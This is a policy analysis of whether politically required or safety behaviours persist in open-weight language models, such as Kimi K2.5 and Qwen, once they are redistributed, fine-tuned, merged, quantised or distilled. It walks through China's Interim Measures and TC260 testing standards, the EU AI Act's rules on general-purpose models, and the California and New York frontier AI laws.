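# Whether Values Required by One Jurisdiction Persist When Open-Weight Models Are Redistributed

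## Where a model's values are held and what a download copies

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts through training until the model gives useful replies to text. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Governments have begun to set requirements for what models produce. China requires political conformity in generated content, and Western governments expect safeguards against serious misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. These requirements are easiest to enforce against a company that runs a service. Once the weights are public, people in other countries run their own copies, and it is unclear whether those copies still have the required behaviour and whether anyone has to preserve it.

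Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up backed by Alibaba and Tencent, released Kimi K2.5 on 26 January 2026 on Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2.5*, lists dozens of weight files of 9.81 gigabytes each, some small text files, and the commands for running the model on one's own server. In under two months, American companies were running it on their servers. NVIDIA (2026) offered a hosted trial under its own terms of service, and Fireworks AI, which rents out access to models, hosted it under a commercial arrangement with the next firm in the distribution chain.

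That firm was Cursor, the American maker of a code editor. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), it chose Kimi K2.5 after comparing candidate models on coding knowledge and similar measures. It then trained the model further on a large body of text, mostly code, and afterward used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This training changed all the weights. The model's score on Cursor's own coding benchmark rose from 36.0 to 61.3. Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the pretraining, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026).

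Cursor launched the result as Composer 2 and did not mention Kimi. VentureBeat reported that a developer found out within hours by routing the editor's traffic through a proxy and reading the model's ID in an outgoing request. Moonshot then publicly congratulated Cursor and, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, described the access through Fireworks as "part of an authorized commercial partnership". So the use was licensed, but customers could not tell from the product's name that a Chinese laboratory had done the first part of the training.

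Cursor's report gives little indication of whether Composer 2 has inherited any political restriction, meaning a tendency to refuse, deflect or give an official line on politically sensitive subjects. The report describes rewards for coding style, communication and sensible tool use, and names extra evaluations covering behavior such as handling ambiguous prompts, unwanted edits and interruptions. None of these would show how the model responds to a question about Chinese politics.

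### The four places

A developer can put a value into a model's training data, into later training on preferred answers, into the instructions the model receives at run time, or into filters around the model. A download copies the effects of the training data and the later training.

Training data shapes a model's values without anyone writing a rule. If much of the text on a subject comes from state media, the model learns to predict the state's framing. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, cite earlier research that found state-controlled media in training corpora and found that exposure to it shifts a model towards more favorable portrayals of the institutions and leaders that the media promotes. People who download a model get the effect of its training data, usually without the data itself. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen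 notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data required by the standard definition of open source AI.

Later training on preferred answers is more deliberate. The developer shows the model examples of good replies, or rewards replies that human raters or another model prefer. This teaches the model which requests to decline. Most of what users recognise as a model's manners probably comes from this stage. Like the first stage, it changes the weights, so the file contains whatever the model learned from it.

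Run-time instructions are ordinary text. The host puts a system prompt ahead of each conversation to tell the model what role to play and what to avoid. Composer 2, for example, receives a system message along with descriptions of its tools, recent file information and the user's task. None of that is in the weights. However, the text files in a download often include a template for laying out a conversation, and some developers write a default instruction into it. That instruction is copied with the download, but anyone with a text editor can delete it.

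Filters are programs separate from the model that inspect requests or replies and can block them. When Cursor tested rival models on a public set of coding tasks, OpenAI's safety filters refused five tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3-Codex, and Cursor scored those tasks as zero. A filter like this stays on the company's servers. Developers can also publish filters, but as separate items. Alibaba's Qwen team lists its moderation model, Qwen3Guard, in a different collection from its chat models, so a host who wants the filter has to download it as well.

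The serving layer consists of the instructions, the filters and the software that runs them. Liu and colleagues argue that restrictions enforced in the serving layer bind only the provider's own service, while restrictions absorbed into the weights accompany every later copy, fine-tune and deployment. This must be true of exact copies, because their weights are identical. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so no one can know in advance whether a fine-tuned model will keep a restriction. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiments cannot distinguish restrictions in the weights from those in the serving layer. Anyone who sees a model refuse a request in its developer's app has the same difficulty, because the app combines all four places the refusal could come from.

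### Kinds of derivative

A derivative is a model made from another model. The four main kinds keep very different amounts of the original.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples to change a model's behaviour. It starts from the original model's weights and keeps whatever the new training does not change. Composer 2 is an extensive fine-tune, in which training could change every weight. Most people do much lighter fine-tuning by training an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that works alongside the original weights without changing them. Removing the adapter restores the original model, but while it is attached, the model's behaviour can change a good deal even though the original weights are intact.

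A merge combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them, usually with no further training. The merged model's behavior is a blend of the original models' behavior, and which of them it will most resemble on a given subject is hard to predict without testing it.

Quantisation stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model runs on less hardware. A quantised copy keeps the whole model, with some rounding errors, and is the closest of the four kinds to a plain copy. In *Kimi-K2.5*, Thireus publishes a quantised copy of Moonshot's model, with tools that choose the mix of precisions to fit the user's available memory.

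Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student keeps none of the teacher's weights and can learn only what appears in the outputs chosen for its training. If those outputs are all solved mathematics problems, they may never include the teacher's position on Taiwan. But the student often starts with weights from another model, as when DeepSeek, another Chinese laboratory, made several small models by training Alibaba's Qwen models on the outputs of its own R1. Third parties have since published quantised copies of these small models. A refusal in one of those copies could come from Alibaba's original weights, DeepSeek's training or the rounding of weights during quantisation.

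Some types of derivative are much more common than others on Hugging Face. One undated count, *hf derivatives monthly*, lists 134,553 derivatives of Qwen models, including 94,320 adapters, 28,908 fine-tunes of the weights themselves and 9,564 quantised copies. It lists no merges for any of the organisations at the top of its list, more likely because of how the dataset sorts models than because there are none.

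### How far the copies have spread

By the end of November 2026, Hugging Face held more than 3 million public models, more than 170,000 of them derived from Qwen, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the platform's autumn report. The figure of "more than 100,000" Qwen derivatives, which still circulates, dates from March. In August the platform counted 151,448, growing by 180 to 210 a day, according to a passage that Constellation Research quotes. Four months at that rate gives a little over 170,000, which is consistent with the November count.

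Alibaba reports much larger numbers, telling Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives and had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* compared this with Hugging Face's count of 2.045 billion Qwen downloads for the year to August. Part of the gap may arise because Alibaba runs its own distribution platform, ModelScope, which Hugging Face does not count. The sources may also define derivatives differently. In mid-2025, Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* found about 113,000 models that used Qwen as a base, but over 200,000 repositories with a Qwen tag. By either download count, Qwen is far ahead of Google and Meta, which had 418 million and 227 million downloads in 2026, according to Hugging Face.

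None of these figures measures use. The platform's summer report found that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads and that 1.5% of repositories drew 99.2% of all downloads, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Most derivatives are therefore experiments that almost nobody runs. The counts also understate use because they omit private deployments and Composer 2, which Cursor offers only through its own product without publishing the weights.

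Many new open models are built on Chinese ones. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, report that 63% of the new derivatives on Hugging Face in September 2025 had a Chinese base model. The dependence is clearer among the largest models. According to 华尔街见闻, most of the open models above 100 billion parameters (individual weights) that American organisations released between January and July 2026 were fine-tunes, quantised copies, format conversions or hardware adaptations of Chinese models. Governments also build on Chinese models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, note that Singapore's national AI programme based a recent model on Qwen.

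### Why nobody can recall the weights

A company that hosts its own model can tighten a filter or withdraw the model, and the change reaches every user at once. It cannot do this with downloaded weights, which are files that can run offline and contain nothing that contacts the developer. If Moonshot deleted Kimi K2.5 from Hugging Face, new visitors could no longer download it from that page, but the copies on other companies' servers, the quantised versions and the files on private disks would work as before. Releasing a corrected version would not help much either, because holders of the old one could ignore it.

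Moonshot could not list those holders either. Cheung and Wang point out that after people have modified the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor the regulator can see where the files went. Meinhardt and colleagues write that researchers have a similar problem. They have download counts, derivative counts and some usage statistics from cloud services, but no central source of complete information.

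Holding the weights appeals to many users. A bank or ministry that has them can run the model on confidential data, and no foreign supplier can cut it off. Releasing the weights also helps Chinese developers reach customers who don't trust them. In an interview that Cheung and Wang quote, Li Zixuan of Zhipu, a Beijing laboratory, said his company had to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API", meaning access to a model on the company's servers.

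A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run them at a scale that would threaten China's national security. That argument is fair for Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, but much weaker for the models people mostly download. Among models of known size, those with under one billion parameters account for 83% of downloads on Hugging Face, and a model that small runs on a laptop.

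### Behavioural and legal persistence

Behavioural persistence means that a downloaded copy or derivative still shows the required behaviour when someone tests it. Legal persistence means that someone who holds or offers it still has a duty to maintain that behaviour. Testing the model provides evidence of the first, but establishing the second requires knowing who offers the model, to whom, and in which country.

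If a company in Ohio hosts an unchanged copy of a Chinese model for American customers, and the model's later training taught it to deflect questions about the 1989 Tiananmen protests, the copy will deflect them too because its weights are identical. But China's content rule, Article 4 of its Interim Measures on generative AI, does not bind the company, because the rule applies to services offered to the public in mainland China and the company offers none there. The company may keep the deflection out of indifference or because it has never noticed it, but it is free to remove the behavior through further training.

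Suppose a developer removes the restriction by fine-tuning and publishes the result, and a firm in Shanghai builds a public chatbot on it. The legal duty still applies in full, so the firm has to put the restriction back. It can do this without changing the weights, and a system prompt and a filter might be enough. Anyone else who downloaded the same fine-tune would still get a model without the restriction, however strictly the Shanghai firm restricted its chatbot.

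A contract can also pass duties on to people who build on a model. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5, as quoted by a user in *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on Cursor's forum, adds one condition to a standard permissive licence and extends it to derivative works. The condition doesn't restrict the model's answers, but it requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently.

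## What China's content rules require and whom they bind

China's demand for political conformity in AI output comes mainly from one regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued it with six other government bodies in July 2023, and it took effect on 15 August. An unofficial English translation appears in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Fewer than ten of the regulation's 24 articles determine what a model must do and who must ensure that it does.

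### What the Interim Measures require

Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of national, social and personal virtues. It bans content that incites subversion or the overthrow of the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, incites separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability. The same clause bans the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, which many other countries also restrict, and "fake and harmful information", which could cover a very wide range of content. Later clauses deal with discrimination, intellectual property, privacy and accuracy. The article does not specify when a discussion of Taiwan's history becomes incitement to separatism.

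Article 2 limits the Measures to services for the public in mainland China and expressly excludes companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. For example, a bank in Shenzhen that runs a model only for its own staff is outside the Measures.

The duties therefore depend on offering a service. Article 22 defines a provider as anyone who offers one, including through an API. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content, so the law treats a chatbot's replies much like the company's own publications. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop and remove it, report it, and correct the problem, for instance by training the model further. Article 21 provides for penalties ranging from warnings to suspension of the service, and for prosecution if the conduct is a crime.

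Article 17 also requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities, but only for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". An earlier draft would have made every provider apply for an assessment before launching a public service, according to the Library of Congress (2023). In *AI in Chains*, an early commentary on the Measures, Qi expected the narrower final wording to make little difference, because the government could interpret it broadly enough to cover nearly any provider that serves the public.

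Article 20 covers services provided from abroad. If a foreign service does not meet Chinese requirements, the CAC notifies other agencies, which take "technical measures" against it, presumably blocking. The article lets the authorities keep a service out of the mainland but gives them no say over how it operates for users elsewhere.

### How the duty becomes a test

An engineer cannot tell from Article 4 whether a model complies. In February 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a usable test in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually called TC260-003. The document lists 31 risks. Eight are classed as violations of socialist core values and repeat Article 4 almost word for word. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover commercial violations, individual rights and the reliability of specialised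 services.

The provider must write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each of the first 17 and at least 20 for each of the others. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of these at random, and at least 90% of the model's replies must be free of every listed risk. They repeat the test using human reviewers, keyword searches and classification software to check the replies. The provider also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should not. When tested on at least 300 questions from each set, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and at most 5% of the second.

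A model could pass the 90% test while failing every plainly political question. Three of the 31 risks are plainly political: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism. If a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 50 for each risk, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 75 questions on these three, and the pass mark allows 100 mistakes. The refusal test is much harder to pass without political restrictions. In a bank of 500, the same three risks supply at least 60 questions, or about 36 in a sample of 300. The model may answer only 15 of the 300, so one without any political restriction would almost certainly fail.

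Some of the questions a model should not refuse are about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a model that declined to discuss China at all would also fail. The developer has to train the model to give acceptable answers on these subjects, and anyone who later looks only for refusals will miss that part of the training.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and has been in force since 1 November 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). It kept the sizes of the question banks and all three percentages but changed their status. The 90% rate is in the main text, while the bank sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". The main text requires only that the model refuse obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to obtain illegal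 content, and answer everything else. The appendix also calls for questions in every language the service supports, such as Chinese and English, which TC260-003 did not.

Neither document is law. *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024) explains that the "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which companies may choose whether to follow. An earlier Geopolitechs article, *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, describes TC260-003 as legally unenforceable but essential to regulators, who had no other detailed standard for the assessments under Article 17. The introduction to GB/T 45654-2025 lists filing, testing and evaluation as the standard's uses. A company that needs to file has a strong reason to meet a voluntary standard if officials use it to review the filing. How strictly officials apply the standard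 is less certain. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that the more stringent parts are enforceable, given how fast Chinese companies replace their models and how hard they compete.

A note in both documents, important for anyone who downloads the weights, defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, without other processing. Assessors score that output, so a filter that blocks forbidden replies before they reach the user does not count toward the 90% rate. A system prompt might help, and neither document rules one out, but training is the dependable method. GB/T 45654-2025 suggests safety fine-tuning as one way to meet its requirements.

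Both documents set rules for training data, so they shape the weights as well as the service. A provider may not use a source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". In a manual check of at least 4,000 items from the training data, at least 96% must be acceptable. TC260-003 also barred training on information that Chinese authorities block, a clause that the national standard lacks.

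### Whether published weights must keep the values

None of these texts requires a developer to keep the required values in weights that it publishes for users abroad. Article 2 limits the Measures to services for the public in mainland China, and TC260-003 defines the services it covers in the same way. The definition in GB/T 45654-2025 refers only to "the public", without naming a territory. That omission probably has no legal effect, because a recommended standard that supports filing under the Measures can hardly extend their scope.

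Publication inside China is a harder case. A developer that uploads weights to Alibaba's ModelScope offers them to the mainland public, and Article 22's definition of a provider includes services offered by unspecified "other means", which could be read to cover a download. The more natural reading is that the provider is whoever runs the model for the public, since the file generates nothing until someone runs it. The duties in the Measures fit only that person. Removing illegal content, warning users and suspending accounts all require seeing what people do with the model, and a developer can't see what they do with a copy on someone else's computer.

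GB/T 45654-2025 has a section on models that run on a user's own device. The provider must include a keyword filter that keeps logs, push security updates when the device is online, and have users activate the service through official channels. These duties suit a phone maker that builds an assistant into its phones, but a developer that has only published a model file cannot perform them, because people can run the file with any software they like.

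The government may still get what it wants without a written rule. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government can certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means". Officials with that power could also ask for changes to a model before release, and a company that needs their goodwill would find it hard to refuse.

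Developers have their own reasons to train the values in, mainly cost. A company that runs a chatbot in China needs a model that passes the test there. To publish a version without the restrictions, it would have to repeat at least the later training, then test and maintain two models. If the restrictions come from filtered training data, it would also have to repeat the most expensive stage of training. Few foreign customers would pay for an unrestricted version, since most want a model for code or documents and seldom ask it about Chinese politics.

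A separate foreign version would also be a risk at home. Mainland users could download it, and the company would have to persuade its regulator that a file published under its name was not a service. Under TC260-003, a company that assesses its own service must have the report signed by its legal representative and by the managers responsible for safety and for legal review, so senior people would have to explain the second version. The company also has a commercial reason to release the compliant version, because Chinese firms that build public services on an open model face the same test, and a model that already passes saves them work.

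The request for questions in every supported language makes foreign users more likely to notice the result. A Chinese chatbot that also works in English has to behave acceptably in English, so its developer has a reason to train the restriction in both languages. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud helped draft GB/T 45654-2025 and must know its tests well. Webster assumes that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights at release. How much a particular model has needs to be measured, because developers could respond to all of these incentives with careless or minimal training.

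### A foreign model inside China

The Measures apply differently when the model comes from abroad. Suppose a company in Chengdu builds a study assistant for the Chinese public on Llama, a family of open-weight models from the American company Meta. Meta had no reason to train Llama to uphold socialist values, and the Measures impose no duties on Meta for publishing the weights, so every duty falls on the Chengdu company.

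The company has to write the question banks and test Llama on them. An unmodified Llama would probably answer many political questions that it should refuse. A filter on the finished service might satisfy Article 4, which concerns what users receive, but it would not help meet the 90% rate, which concerns the model's direct output. So the company will probably fine-tune the model. It then has to run the assessment, file if Article 17 applies, monitor the service and organise another assessment after each important update. If it later switches to a better Llama, it will have to repeat much of this work.

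The data rules are hard for the company in Chengdu to follow because it has its own fine-tuning examples but not Meta's data. Both documents define training data to include pretraining text, and assessors are supposed to draw samples from all of it. TC260-003 let a provider mark a requirement "not applicable" and explain why, which may be how such firms handled the missing data. GB/T 45654-2025 has no provision for providers that build on another developer's weights.

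For a time it seemed that the company could not use Llama for this purpose. TC260-003 required anyone building a service on a third party's foundation model to use one that its developer had filed with the authorities. Geopolitechs noted that research and development were exempt, but warned that enforcement would hurt the many Chinese start-ups then using Llama 2. It also suggested that, besides controlling content, the government might want Chinese companies to depend on Chinese models.

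In May 2024, less than three months later, TC260 released a draft of the national standard for comment without the requirement (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2024). Geopolitechs called this the most significant change in the draft and attributed it to objections from industry and experts. It read the change as allowing companies to fine-tune Llama 3 and offer the result to the public.

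The final text of GB/T 45654-2025 does not contain the requirement either. Its closest provision recommends that providers disclose which foundation model they use, and assessors treat that item as optional. However, Article 7 of the Measures still requires foundation models to come from "lawful sources", without defining the phrase, and the standard does not expressly withdraw TC260-003. A careful company would therefore ask its local regulator before building on an unfiled model. On the texts alone, though, China now permits a company to offer a public service built on a foreign open model, as long as the company adds the required values.

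### What officials and scholars say about open weights

Chinese authorities have begun to discuss the risks of open weights, so far in documents without legal force. The most developed is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre first published in 2024 under the CAC's guidance and updated to Version 2.0 in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes Version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of what can go wrong with open weights. The risks it covers are that defects in a base model can spread to everything people build on it, and that criminals can more easily train "malicious models" of their own.

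Sheehan and Singer find the proposed remedy unsatisfying because it only calls for better assessment of how flaws spread. The drafters added a method for grading risk but did not ask developers to make restrictions durable or to track copies. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five risk levels, from low to extremely serious. The grade depends on where people use the system, how capable it is and how widely it is deployed. Ten days after publishing the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the grading into a formal standard.

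The CAC's announcement describes the AI Safety Governance Framework as a technical document, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Companies can ignore it without breaking the law, but such documents can quickly become rules in China. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the framework's first version as the foundation for TC260's later standards work. Version 3.0 appeared in September 2026, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*.

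In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for China to encourage open source, then turned to security and controllability. Many observers took the call for open source as a decision in favour of open weights, but Webster concludes from the pairing that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two aims. Meinhardt and colleagues had already cautioned that official support for open models might not last.

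Webster doubts that political dissent would turn the Chinese government against open weights, and thinks a cyberattack or biological weapon developed with a Chinese model would be more likely to do so. To reach many people in China, a dissident has to use platforms that check identities and monitor posts, whichever model wrote the text. Officials can therefore tolerate a model without political restrictions on someone's private computer. This is an outsider's reading of official thinking, but it fits the Measures, which regulate services to the public and not private use.

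Chinese legal scholars have gone further than the officials and proposed controls on model release. Cheung and Wang describe three tiers that Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested at a May 2026 roundtable held by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court. Developers would file basic, general-purpose open models with a regulator. Frontier models would need a security assessment and would be subject to export controls. Technology central to national security would stay closed, or open only within strict limits. Huang Li proposed that the government keep a list of models that nobody may publish, such as those whose weights could help someone make the components of a chemical or biological weapon.

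Other advocates of tiers have helped write the existing rules. Zhang Linghan, who directs the Institute of AI Law at China University of Political Science and Law, has argued for classified regulation, and the same name is listed among the main drafters of both TC260-003 and GB/T 45654-2025. This overlap makes it easier to imagine tiers becoming a standard, but Cheung and Wang found in August 2026 that the idea had not yet entered legislation.

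All of these proposals concern how dangerous a model is. None would require a developer to ensure that a copy in Brazil or Germany still upholds socialist values. Such a requirement would most likely arise in Chen's lowest tier, because filing under the current rules already involves a content assessment, and a regulator that received filings for open models could ask for one there too. Chen does not appear to have proposed this.

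Zhang Huibin, of Southwest University of Political Science and Law, comes closest to wanting Chinese norms to spread abroad with the model weights. In an article with Xu Lei that Cheung and Wang discuss, Zhang argues that countries that adopt China's open models will also come to accept the technical standards and governance norms attached to them, and that this is more persuasive than exporting rules alone. The norms would spread through habit and dependence, and foreign users would have no duty to keep them.

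The government has started to consider limits on the strongest models. Cheung and Wang cite a Reuters report that the Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss such limits. According to the report, officials at the meetings also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. Draft export controls followed in October 2026, and Concordia AI judged that they are "not the end of open weight".

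## What Western rules ask of a model released for download

Western governments have no equivalent of China's Interim Measures. The phrase "Western safety expectations" covers paperwork and risk-management duties, conditions on government purchases, and criminal offences. Most of these apply to a company because of something it did, usually training a very large model. Hardly any concern how a model answers a question. The clearest exception is an American purchasing rule against ideological bias, which has little to do with safety.

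### The EU's duties on general-purpose models

The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset typically takes about that much computation. Many of the small models that dominate downloads on Hugging Face therefore probably fall outside the category, although a smaller model can still qualify if it is general enough.

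Under the AI Act, the provider is the company that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The Commission interprets placing a model on the market to include offering it for download, as well as through an API. A Chinese laboratory that offers its weights to Europeans can therefore be a provider without running any service in Europe. China's Interim Measures leave open whether a download counts as placing a model on the market.

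Providers must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. They must also give documentation to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider based outside the EU must first appoint a representative inside it. These duties apply to the company and don't affect what the model will refuse, so a developer could meet all of them with a model that had no safety training.

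*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the people who handle a model into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The duties above fall on foundation model providers. A fine-tuner counts as a provider only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and even then must document only the modification.

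### The open-source exemption

A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence need not provide either kind of documentation or appoint an EU representative. To qualify, the licence must allow anyone to use, change and redistribute the model, and the developer must not monetise it. The weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model must also be public. Some popular licences, including Kimi K2.5's, add commercial conditions, so an "open" model does not automatically qualify. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory for all providers.

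The Commission justifies the exemption by saying that open models contribute to research and are more transparent. Those are reasonable grounds for waiving documentation, since an engineer with the weights and the architecture can find out much of what the documents would contain. They are poor grounds for excusing a developer from managing dangerous capabilities, because publishing a model makes it easier to misuse as well as to inspect. This is probably why the exemption does not cover models "with systemic risk", whose providers must meet every obligation whatever licence they choose.

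The Act presumes that a model belongs in that class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the threshold for general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is less capable than its training computation implies. Parameter count alone doesn't show whether a model meets the threshold, even one as large as Kimi K2.5, because the computation also depends on how much text the developer used and how many of the parameters are active at once.

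Providers of these models must test them, including with adversarial attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft. These duties are the closest EU law comes to requiring a safeguard, but they don't list anything the model must refuse. The provider decides which measures reduce the risk, and the AI Office judges whether they are adequate.

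Some of these duties make less sense when a developer publishes the weights. The developer can test the model and mitigate its risks only before release, and can report incidents only if it hears about them. Protecting the weights from theft is pointless once anyone can download them.

This part of the Act imposes no risk-management duties on the provider of an open model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, unless the Commission designates the model. In *DeepSeek*, a paper by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, European officials said regulators feared a race to the bottom, in which companies would neglect basic guardrails to release small models quickly. The compute threshold could allow this by exempting small models from those duties.

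### The Code of Practice

Providers can voluntarily use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet their legal duties. The European Commission says that it and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose. Companies that don't sign have the same duties but must prove compliance in some other way.

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A developer that releases an ordinary model under a qualifying open licence needs little beyond the copyright chapter, because the exemption removes the documentation duties that the transparency chapter covers. According to the European Commission, the safety and security chapter is for the most advanced models. It calls for mitigations that can withstand attacks, including fine-tuning attacks, and that suit how the developer releases the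 model. Its measures for securing the weights apply until the developer publishes the weights.

For open weights, the reference to fine-tuning is the most important part. A refusal that withstands clever prompts but disappears after an hour of fine-tuning might be adequate for a model behind an API, where the company controls the weights, but it would be hard to defend for a downloadable model. However, the Code applies this standard to the developer's decision before release and does not require people who later fine-tune the model to preserve the refusal.

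Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed the Code as of January 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta had declined to sign. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral had signed, and xAI had accepted only the safety and security chapter. It is unclear whether any Chinese developer has joined since, but the Commission updates its public list of signatories as signatures arrive.

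It is also unclear whether any Chinese developer has appointed a representative under Article 54 of the AI Act. The representative must ensure that the model meets the EU's rules, according to the summary in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 54*, so appointing one would give regulators someone in Europe to question. The lack of a representative doesn't prove a breach, because the open-source exemption also covers this duty. EU data protection law has a separate representative requirement, which *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026) calls an important enforcement lever, but meeting it does not satisfy Article 54.

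### What the EU can enforce in December 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and order corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

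A provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply. This grace period covers DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, but not Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026.

An amending law known as the AI Omnibus delayed other parts of the Act but not these dates. It moved the rules on high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. An "AI system" here is a finished application, such as a chatbot or a program for screening job applicants, not the model inside it. The rules on systems cover the product and its use, so they can apply to a European company that builds on a downloaded model even when the model's developer is exempt.

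Since August 2026, certain systems have had to tell people they are dealing with an AI and mark generated content, for instance with a watermark. Providers of generators that were already on the market have more time to comply with the marking rule, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. If the original developer added watermarks in the serving layer, a company that downloads only the weights has to add its own.

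Supervision is divided the same way. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus makes the AI Office solely responsible for supervising systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The AI Office would therefore generally supervise a chatbot that Alibaba built on Qwen and offered in Europe, while a national authority would usually supervise one that a small German company built on the same weights.

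The Commission's guidelines are not law, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that disagrees with their compute thresholds or their interpretation of "placing on the market" should expect to argue its case.

### California and New York

Congress has not passed a comparable law, but two states have passed their own. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

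New York's law has changed a good deal since the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended law closely resembles California's, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

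The RAISE Act and SB 53 both apply to anyone who trains a "frontier model" using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than 500 million dollars in revenue the previous year. Under the RAISE Act, these large developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing their models' risks, according to Davis Polk. Frontier developers must also file disclosures and report safety incidents. SB 53 has the same basic design.

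These duties apply to the company that trains the model. A large developer that promises in its framework to test whether fine-tuning removes a safeguard must keep that promise, but it largely chooses which safeguards to use. A start-up that downloads the finished model and removes its refusals has normally not trained a frontier model, so neither law would require it to restore them.

The New York law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A Chinese model running on a server in Manhattan could therefore be covered. The duties would still fall on the laboratory that trained the model, and only if the laboratory met the thresholds. Alibaba easily passes the revenue test, so whether it had duties for Qwen would depend on how much computation it used.

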